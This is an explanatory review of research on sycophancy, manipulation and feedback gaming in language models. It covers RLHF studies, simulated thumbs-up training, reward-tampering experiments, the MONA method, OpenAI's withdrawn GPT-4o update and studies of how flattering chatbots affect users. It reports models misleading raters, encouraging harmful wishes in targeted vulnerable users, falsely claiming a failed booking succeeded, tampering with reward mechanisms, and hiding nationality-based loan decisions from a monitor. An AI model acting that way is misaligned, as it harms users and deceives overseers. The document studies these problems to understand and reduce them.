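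A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also end up changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he would hate being one. Once he becomes a poet, he will rate every further step of encouragement at −10. A system that serves his original ambition persuades him to write and keeps encouraging him even after his ratings turn negative.

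Shortening the system's planning horizon gives only partial protection, in part because a system with a short horizon doesn't account for delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click now but later reduces the reader's trust in the site, so a system trained only on the next click will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead will stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

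### Eight goals, and why none wins

Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that designers might give a system when preferences can change. The table applies each goal to Bob, who begins as a sceptic, and to Derek, who begins as an ambitious man who has written no poems.

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | With Bob | With Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
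| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
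| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designers have chosen | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

ParetoUD allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as well as having no system. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

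Final reward constrains the system least. Even with a single step, the system earns 100 if it shows Bob a conspiracy theory and he becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he remains a sceptic and it earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this goal because raters compare answers after reading them. They also list RLHF under myopic reward because training considers one answer at a time. Both descriptions can hold, since a single answer can change the rater's mind before the rating.

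Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD handle both men well, but Carroll and colleagues give another example that is harder for them. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once she has energy. Every number matches Bob's, so a rule that works only from the numbers cannot get Diana moving without also converting Bob. Some people would say that Diana has a right to be left in peace, but even they would probably see a difference between the two cases that the numbers don't capture.

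The cautious goals fail because they recommend inaction in almost every case. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, so a goal that forbids changing how a person would have developed rules out the benefit along with the harm. Privileged reward could handle Bob and Diana correctly, but only because someone has already decided which version of each is right. It can also backfire, since serving the ambitious Derek produces the unhappy Derek.

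One objection is that the result depends on invented scores. If Bob dreaded becoming a believer, he would score the first exposure far below −100, and the incentive to convert him would vanish. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the believer could then raise his own scores to restore the incentive, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. A more practical limit is that the model compares everything with a system that does nothing, and doing nothing is hard to define for a news feed that has to show something. The model also assumes that designers know every version of a person and how each turns into the next. That assumption makes the designers' task easier, so the difficulty would remain if they knew less. These arguments establish only what training rewards, and experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to such behaviour.

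### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgements makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests.

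The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion parameters each, using standard RLHF software. For the reading task they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The programming task had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so a program earned reward by passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot study that people usually check code with a few simple tests. The automatic reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

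People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 readers from a freelancing site, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
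|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so nearly all the extra approval went to answers that were no better.

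Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect did not come from a few careless people. The evaluators of programs even spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of the human-like rewards. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

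The reading task was very hard for the evaluators. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed. Even before the model went through this training, the evaluators were wrong over 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators who can't check an argument against the text have to judge it by how it sounds. Raters with more time might have been harder to mislead, although in practice raters and website visitors often work quickly too.

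This is feedback gaming. The evaluators wanted the right answer and were paid more for finding it, and there is no sign that their standards changed. The models learned what earned reward from a substitute for human raters, not from these evaluators, who saw only the finished answers. What the models learned also worked on people.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But if they are right about the bugs, the figures in the table may largely reflect a faulty training run, so it would be unwise to cite them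 as the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). This doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, but the ratings did not prevent it.

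### Training on thumbs up

Paid raters are expensive, but companies can collect thumbs-up ratings from millions of users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might happen if developers trained models directly on those ratings. One language model simulated the users and gave the ratings, and another learned from them through repeated rounds of conversation and retraining. The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the two decision researchers, which can learn from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs.

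The learner began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe and that behaved almost entirely well at the start. In the first round of experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way:

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish the user already had | To encourage the wish |
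| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To make the user more likely to try it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

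Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, but the four kinds of conversation differ. The therapy and political users already wanted support, and the model learned to provide it. The traveller wanted a ticket and approved only because they couldn't see that the booking had failed, so a look at the booking record would have reversed the rating. Only the advice conversations come close to feedback influence, because the model changed what the user did and the rating then came from someone who had enjoyed the result. But the researchers had programmed the users to enjoy it, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to win approval by changing a user, much as simulated recommenders learned user tampering, but it can't show how often this would work on real people.

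### Two users in a hundred

Most people discussing their problems with a model probably would not reward it for encouraging them to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. They described a minority of users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and had them reward encouragement of their harmful wishes, while the others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares, and it didn't depend on telling the model outright that these users were gullible.

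An example with invented figures shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose sound advice gets approval from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement gets approval from 10% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice gets approval 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 88.6% of the time. Giving everyone encouragement gets only 11.6%, so no developer would end up with that. Giving sound advice to ordinary users and encouragement to gameable ones gets 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 90.0%. The gain of 1.4 points is hard to notice in an average, but training keeps favouring this behaviour as long as the model can tell the users apart.

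Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language often didn't reveal the change, even in models trained only on gameable users. On these tests, the model trained with 2% of such users was indistinguishable from the original. The tests give every model the same neutral prompts, so they don't include the gameable users the model learned to single out.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only in part. The researchers mixed in data from two safety datasets, one of them hh-rlhf, making up as much as 75% of the training examples. This hardly reduced harmful replies in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' benchmark scores, which could reassure a developer who relied on them. The researchers also had a second model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter; several reduced the harm, and none was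 clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the outright lies, but the model learned subtler steering instead.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before replying. This text almost always defended harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's words. In rare cases it contained an openly harmful aim. They named the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", since the justifications followed whatever training had rewarded. They did not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer.

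### How much simulated users can show

Language models playing users may reward things real people would not. Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a small minority of real users whose ratings can be gamed. They argue that people like validation, rate answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf, and that some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. These reasons make it plausible that such users exist, but they don't support the particular pattern of rewards in the simulation, and the size of the gain depends on that pattern.

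Williams and colleagues also argue that paid raters should be harder to game than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge it and can learn only what works on raters in general. People who rate their own conversations, as the hh-rlhf raters did, are an exception, since they reveal things about themselves as they talk. If so, a demonstration with paid raters would be a conservative guide to what could happen with users, and they cite Wen's experiment as such a demonstration with real people. Carroll has since co-written the critique of Wen's experiment, so that support is much weaker than it looked in 2024.

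Dividing users into gameable and non-gameable may also be too simple. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that users' susceptibility to manipulative answers varied with framing and was strongest when the model appealed to authority or emotion. The same person might therefore resist one approach and yield to another. If so, a population where 2% are vulnerable on one topic could contain many more who are vulnerable on at least one topic. Some effects lasted until a follow-up a week later, and repeated exposure was associated with slower recovery. A change that lasts a week could still affect users' feedback when developers collect the next round of ratings.

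It is also unclear how planning ahead affects manipulation. Theorists had expected the worst influence from systems that look far ahead, but these conversations ran for only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training was unstable and harm did not clearly increase. They attributed this to a weakness in their method and predict that better long-horizon training will make manipulation more effective. However, the clickbait example shows that longer planning can also discourage some kinds of influence.

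### From flattery to the reward itself

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to earn undeserved reward by pleasing raters would go on to the more serious misbehaviour of altering the mechanism that computes its reward. They built a sequence of training tasks that rewarded known kinds of misbehaviour, beginning with sycophancy.

The model did tamper with its reward, but Williams and colleagues say the more severe behaviour appeared only "in very rare cases", and they describe the training sequence as carefully designed. Wen and colleagues similarly object that the rewards were deliberately easy to exploit and steered the model towards misconduct the researchers already had in mind. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces a model that tampers with its reward. But a few cases are enough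 to show that flattery can lead to tampering.

The feedback came from rewards the researchers had designed, not from raters' judgements, and this kind of tampering does not change people's judgements. It is closer to Everitt and colleagues' corrupted reward channel than to Bob's conversion.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Developers usually respond to a model exploiting its reward by correcting the reward, which works only if somebody notices the exploit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method for cases where nobody does. Unlike path-specific objectives, which Farquhar had also worked on, MONA doesn't require a causal model of the user.

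Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA gives it credit for only two things:

score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The learner can still take actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer understands why they are useful.

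In Bob's three-step case, ordinary training favours showing him conspiracy theories by 100 to 30. Under MONA, the first exposure earns −100, against +10 for doing nothing, and his later enthusiasm as a believer doesn't count. The system would expose him only if the overseer's approval made up the gap of 110. But if Bob were already a believer, the immediate scores would favour more conspiracy theories by 200, and the overseer would have to disapprove strongly enough to outweigh that.

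Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, using the same test for instrumental control incentives that earlier theorists had developed. It still has an incentive to control the present ones, including the approval. They then compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, giving both the same rewards:

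| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | High measured reward, poor programs on independent tests | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| A model rewrites loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decides on them | Decisions still depended on nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
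| A learner on a small grid pushes a block into a hole while a camera watches | Tampered with the camera and collected the reward twice | Did the task as intended |

In the loan task, nationality matched the "correct" decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality necessarily scored lower. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality. The first two settings used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had to arrange them so that cheating was possible and rewarded. In the programming task, they told the model beforehand to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve. The comparison fairly tests the incentive to cheat but doesn't show how often that incentive arises in practice.

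Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address sycophancy. A flattering answer earns its reward in a single step, so there is no later reward to disregard. The same is true of Wen's misleading arguments and of most of the conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated. MONA would be relevant to the advice conversations, where the model gained from a rating that came after the user had acted. One drawback is that a learner that needs an overseer's approval won't discover good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until they saw how the game ended. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch most exploits by monitoring.

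In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite remedy for sycophancy: showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. Raters who saw where bad advice led would presumably mark it down. Farquhar and colleagues tried a form of this in the loan task. They based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, instead of on a forecast, and the decisions began to depend on nationality again. Feedback based on results can expose a single misleading answer, but it also rewards a system for shaping those results. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to deal with misleading answers through scalable oversight, which gives people tools to judge work they couldn't assess unaided.

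## 2025 and 2026: user approval in deployed assistants and its effect on users

A few months after Williams and colleagues simulated training on thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI trained a model partly on real ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

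On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI gave a much fuller one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to the reports engineers write after an outage.

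### An extra reward signal

OpenAI trains each update of ChatGPT with several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects the result. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including newer data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

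An example with invented figures shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a careful answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

careful answer = 1 − 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.2w

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight w exceeds about 0.57. If three changes each raise w by 0.2, starting from zero, the careful answer still scores higher after any one of them alone (0.9 to 0.64), but the flattering answer scores higher after all three (0.72 to 0.70).

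OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model trained partly on users' ratings can become much more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause.

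### What the tests showed before the launch

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of mathematics, coding and chat problems, and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No result reported |
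| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of its launch process. The staff testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' vague unease.

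The phrase "usage patterns" could cover many things. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert interpreted the A/B tests as measuring engagement time. After interviewing current and former employees, the New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the test had been more likely to return to the new version each day, and that this counted for more in the decision than the doubts of the team responsible for the model's tone. OpenAI's two accounts do not mention return visits.

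The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because thumbs ratings were used in both the training and the test. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in a trial as well. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of overlap perilous in 2019. Only the staff testers judged the model independently of users' approval, and they were the ones who noticed something wrong.

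By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model. OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality or other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases, offer a choice of default personalities, and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

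Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, a phrase Cotra had used in 2021 for hypothetical future systems.

### How far the comparison with clicks holds

OpenAI's diagnosis closely resembles the older criticism of engagement signals in recommender systems. Like the platform in Kleinberg's model, the company had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions. If the newspaper's account is right, Krueger and colleagues' warning about choosing between versions by retention also applies, although there is no evidence that the new version made users easier to please.

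Unlike a click, a thumbs-up is a deliberate statement that someone liked an answer, which is the kind of evidence critics of engagement ranking had asked for. Side-by-side preferences are even more deliberate. Both were misleading in April 2025. Asking people what they like is not enough if they are asked immediately after an answer that praises them.

Critics feared that recommenders would change people's tastes gradually, without anyone noticing, whereas the GPT-4o update changed the model abruptly and its faults were plain within three days. That was far too short a time to show whether users' preferences had changed. Because OpenAI removed the version, nobody can now find out whether people would have grown used to the flattery or tired of it.

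A recommender chooses among posts that other people wrote, so it can flatter a user only if someone has written something flattering. An assistant writes its answer for one person after reading what that person says about their life, and can therefore agree with details that no published post mentions. But nobody else sees the answer, so it gives politicians and publishers no reason to write angrier posts for everyone, as engagement ranking might.

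### A model tuned for voters

Earlier the same month, a different model had scored highly with voters on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the source of the votes that Wen and colleagues used. LMArena hides the models' names from voters and ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. It then rescales the scores so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

When Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for the Maverick model, which put it near the top of LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and did not release. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The winning answers were often long, chatty and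 full of emoji. When the released version was added later, it ranked about 32nd.

This behavior pleases raters, but it isn't necessarily sycophancy. Most voters had no opinion for the model to agree with, and many may just have enjoyed the style. Nobody showed that voters mistook bad answers for good ones. The harm fell mostly on readers of the ranking, who took a high score as evidence about a model they could download. The episode also shows that a developer can tune a model to a public vote without seeing voters' future ratings, as long as their tastes are predictable.

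### What "49% more often" means

The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew, was an extreme case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined ordinary models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user and not just the user's claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but still affirms the user. A test that counts agreement with false claims would miss this.

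Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from 2025 or earlier three kinds of text, and had GPT-4o label whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

| Text | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts to a Reddit forum whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
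| 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's summary reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it as a ratio and wrote that a chatbot was 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view. People endorsed the action in 39.1% of the advice cases, so a rate 49% higher would be about 58%. The lowest rate for any model in the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), is 77.2%. On average the models were 48 points above people, or more than twice as likely to endorse the action. The paper does not explain where the 49 comes from, but it is close to the average of the three differences from the human baselines if the missing baseline is taken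 as zero.

Cheng and colleagues' percentages include only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised the action, because the people who checked GPT-4o's labels could not reliably tell silent acceptance from neutrality. This excluded between 57% and 86% of the models' replies to the advice requests, and 69% of the human ones. When the researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, the small models Qwen and Mistral-7B no longer endorsed actions more often than people did, but the other nine models still did.

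The human answers were also an unusual sample, drawn from professional columnists and the Reddit comments with the most votes. Reddit commenters can be blunt, and one told a user, "You're deluded." Cheng and colleagues present these answers as reflecting American norms, not as a standard for good advice.

For the forum posts, the models could answer only that the poster was or was not in the wrong. Random answers would clear half the posters, so the 51% could mean that models are lenient or that they judge such cases badly. When Cheng and colleagues let the models reply in their own words, the rate was 56%.

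### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to test how sycophantic answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes. In one dispute, a man told his parents at a family Christmas that his wife was pregnant, and his brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, found out. Some participants read a reply that took the man's side, and others read one that criticised him. The researchers also varied the tone of the replies in one of these experiments, and in the other they told some participants that a person had written the replies.

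In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards participants rated their own behaviour and the chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable replies compared with the critical ones, in points on scales that run to 7. The first column is for replies in a neutral tone.

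| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
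| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants with the agreeable chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. These effects were clear but smaller than in the imagined disputes, as one would expect, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

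Neither a friendly tone nor a label saying AI wrote the reply changed these effects on conviction and amends. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. A label warning that an answer comes from AI is therefore unlikely to help.

Participants also had trouble recognising agreement as a fault. In open comments after the live chats, similar shares described the agreeable and the critical chatbot as objective or unbiased (7% and 8%), though few people mentioned objectivity at all. In an account by Stanford University (2026), Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says that users know models flatter them, but he was surprised that flattery was making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" without their knowing it.

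In every round of the live chat, fewer than 10% of the agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view. This omission may explain their effect on users, because a user who hears only about their own feelings has little reason to reconsider, even if every sentence in the reply is true. Li and colleagues would count such an omission as sycophancy when the user needed to hear what was left out.

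### Agreeable, critical and ordinary chatbots

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the critical one had instructions to condemn the user. The 1.03-point gap between the two groups could exist because agreement raised people's conviction, because criticism lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

A University of Michigan experiment came closer to separating the two by measuring people's confidence before and after an AI reply. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, which carries the university's own account, 482 American adults considered one of three dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Each person made a choice, then read a reply that supported or challenged their reasoning. Support raised their confidence, but a challenge did not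 significantly lower it. Challenged participants found the AI more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

If the same holds for real quarrels, most of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found comes from agreement. The Michigan result also suggests that the obvious remedy, a chatbot that simply disagrees more often, may lose users without changing their minds. But in the letters, people who read criticism apologised much more often. The results may differ because the Michigan participants chose an answer and then defended it, while Cheng's imagined a past act that a crowd had already condemned.

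Unlike those two experiments, one by Braden Hall and William Hart included a chatbot that people actually use. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published it online in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in a Korean blog post written with the help of AI, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model with its default settings.

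People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. This supports Cheng's claim that ordinary models behave much like the agreeable chatbot in her experiment, whose rate of endorsement she had checked against commercial models. The results for the challenging chatbot also qualify the Michigan result, since a challenge that doesn't change someone's mind can still make them think harder. But Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether anyone made a better decision.

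Agreement isn't always bad. Someone who has just lost a job may need comfort before advice. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes ongoing research into whether the best amount of agreement varies from person to person. For example, an unconfident new employee might need more encouragement than an experienced manager. The researchers have not yet reported results.

### Why more ratings do not help

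Participants rated the agreeable replies higher, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for them. Developers collect these same judgments, so collecting more would make the problem worse, or at least more certain. Suppose again that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is 0.405. With 100 comparisons, its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, is about 0.2, so the gap is barely distinguishable from zero. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, so the reward model represents the raters' preference for agreement accurately and training can exploit it reliably.

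Random mistakes cancel out with more data, but preferences and mistakes that most raters share do not. The extra comparisons that reduced over-optimisation in Gao's experiments would not help here, because even a model that predicted users' judgments perfectly would favour agreement.

Asking different people could help if they saw what the user cannot. When a user consults an assistant about a quarrel, the person best placed to notice the damage is often the other party, who might otherwise have received an apology. That person never sees or rates the conversation. A user who leaves convinced they were right has no reason to complain, and may be just as satisfied a month later.

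For the same reason, OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would solve only part of the problem. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period catches flattery that users come to regret, as it does clickbait that makes readers lose trust in a site, but it misses flattery that changes what users believe about themselves, because their later ratings will reflect the new belief. Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, also approved of the result in the long run. A user's later satisfaction is useful evidence only if the assistant hasn't shaped the standard by which the user judges.

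Cheng and colleagues suggest making sycophancy visible, since people stop trusting a friend once they realise that the friend's praise is insincere. Doing so should change the ratings of people who preferred the agreeable reply only because they thought it was impartial, but it may not change the ratings of people who simply like hearing that they were right. The experiments cannot distinguish these two groups, because nobody rated the reply a second time after learning how the researchers had set up the chatbot.

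### Whether one conversation changes a preference

The shifts in conviction and in willingness to apologise happened after a single conversation. The conviction of being in the right is a judgment about a past event, and willingness to apologise is an intention about one dispute. A person can change both without wanting anything different from their relationships, so these shifts may not be changes of preference. Some participants may simply have used the scale differently after hearing a verdict, although the difference in their letters suggests that more than their ratings changed.

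The researchers also chose situations in which opinions were likely to move. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues looked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts in which either side could be right, and screened out anyone who had no similar experience. The Michigan dilemmas had no right answer. Decision researchers expect people in these conditions to construct a judgment while answering, and a chatbot's opinion is a strong cue. Evidence from these cases doesn't show that an assistant can talk people out of settled views.

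How long the shift lasts is unknown. Cheng's participants answered immediately after the chat, and the researchers then told them that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance. Telling them was ethical, but it meant that a later survey could not have measured how the effect fades naturally. Earlier findings are mixed. The students' job ratings recovered within a week, while some effects in *When LLMs Manipulate* lasted that long. Even a temporary shift can matter if it stops someone from apologizing, because the other person may have drawn their own conclusions by the time it passes.

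A lasting effect on users' preferences about the assistant would be easier to show than one on their preferences about the quarrel. Participants said they were more likely to consult the agreeable chatbot again. If people did so repeatedly and came to expect agreement, they might rate an honest answer lower than they would have at first. This would be feedback influence, because the assistant's earlier answers would have changed the standard users applied in later ratings. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens. The higher ratings after a single conversation can be explained without such a change, since most people probably liked agreement already.

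Lee cites a Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey did not measure whether the assistant had agreed with what these users already wanted to do.

### What developers say about their models

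Developers have since reported less sycophancy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. In September 2025 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage delusions. Both companies chose the prompts and graded the answers, and both have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

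Cheng's preprint includes GPT-5 as well as a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, several months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Their results depend heavily on how one counts:

| Measure | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: endorsements among replies that took a clear side | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Advice: endorsements among all replies | 19% | 39% |
| Harmful acts: endorsements among replies that took a clear side | 67.4% | 56.6% |
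| Harmful acts: endorsements among all replies | 15% | 4% |

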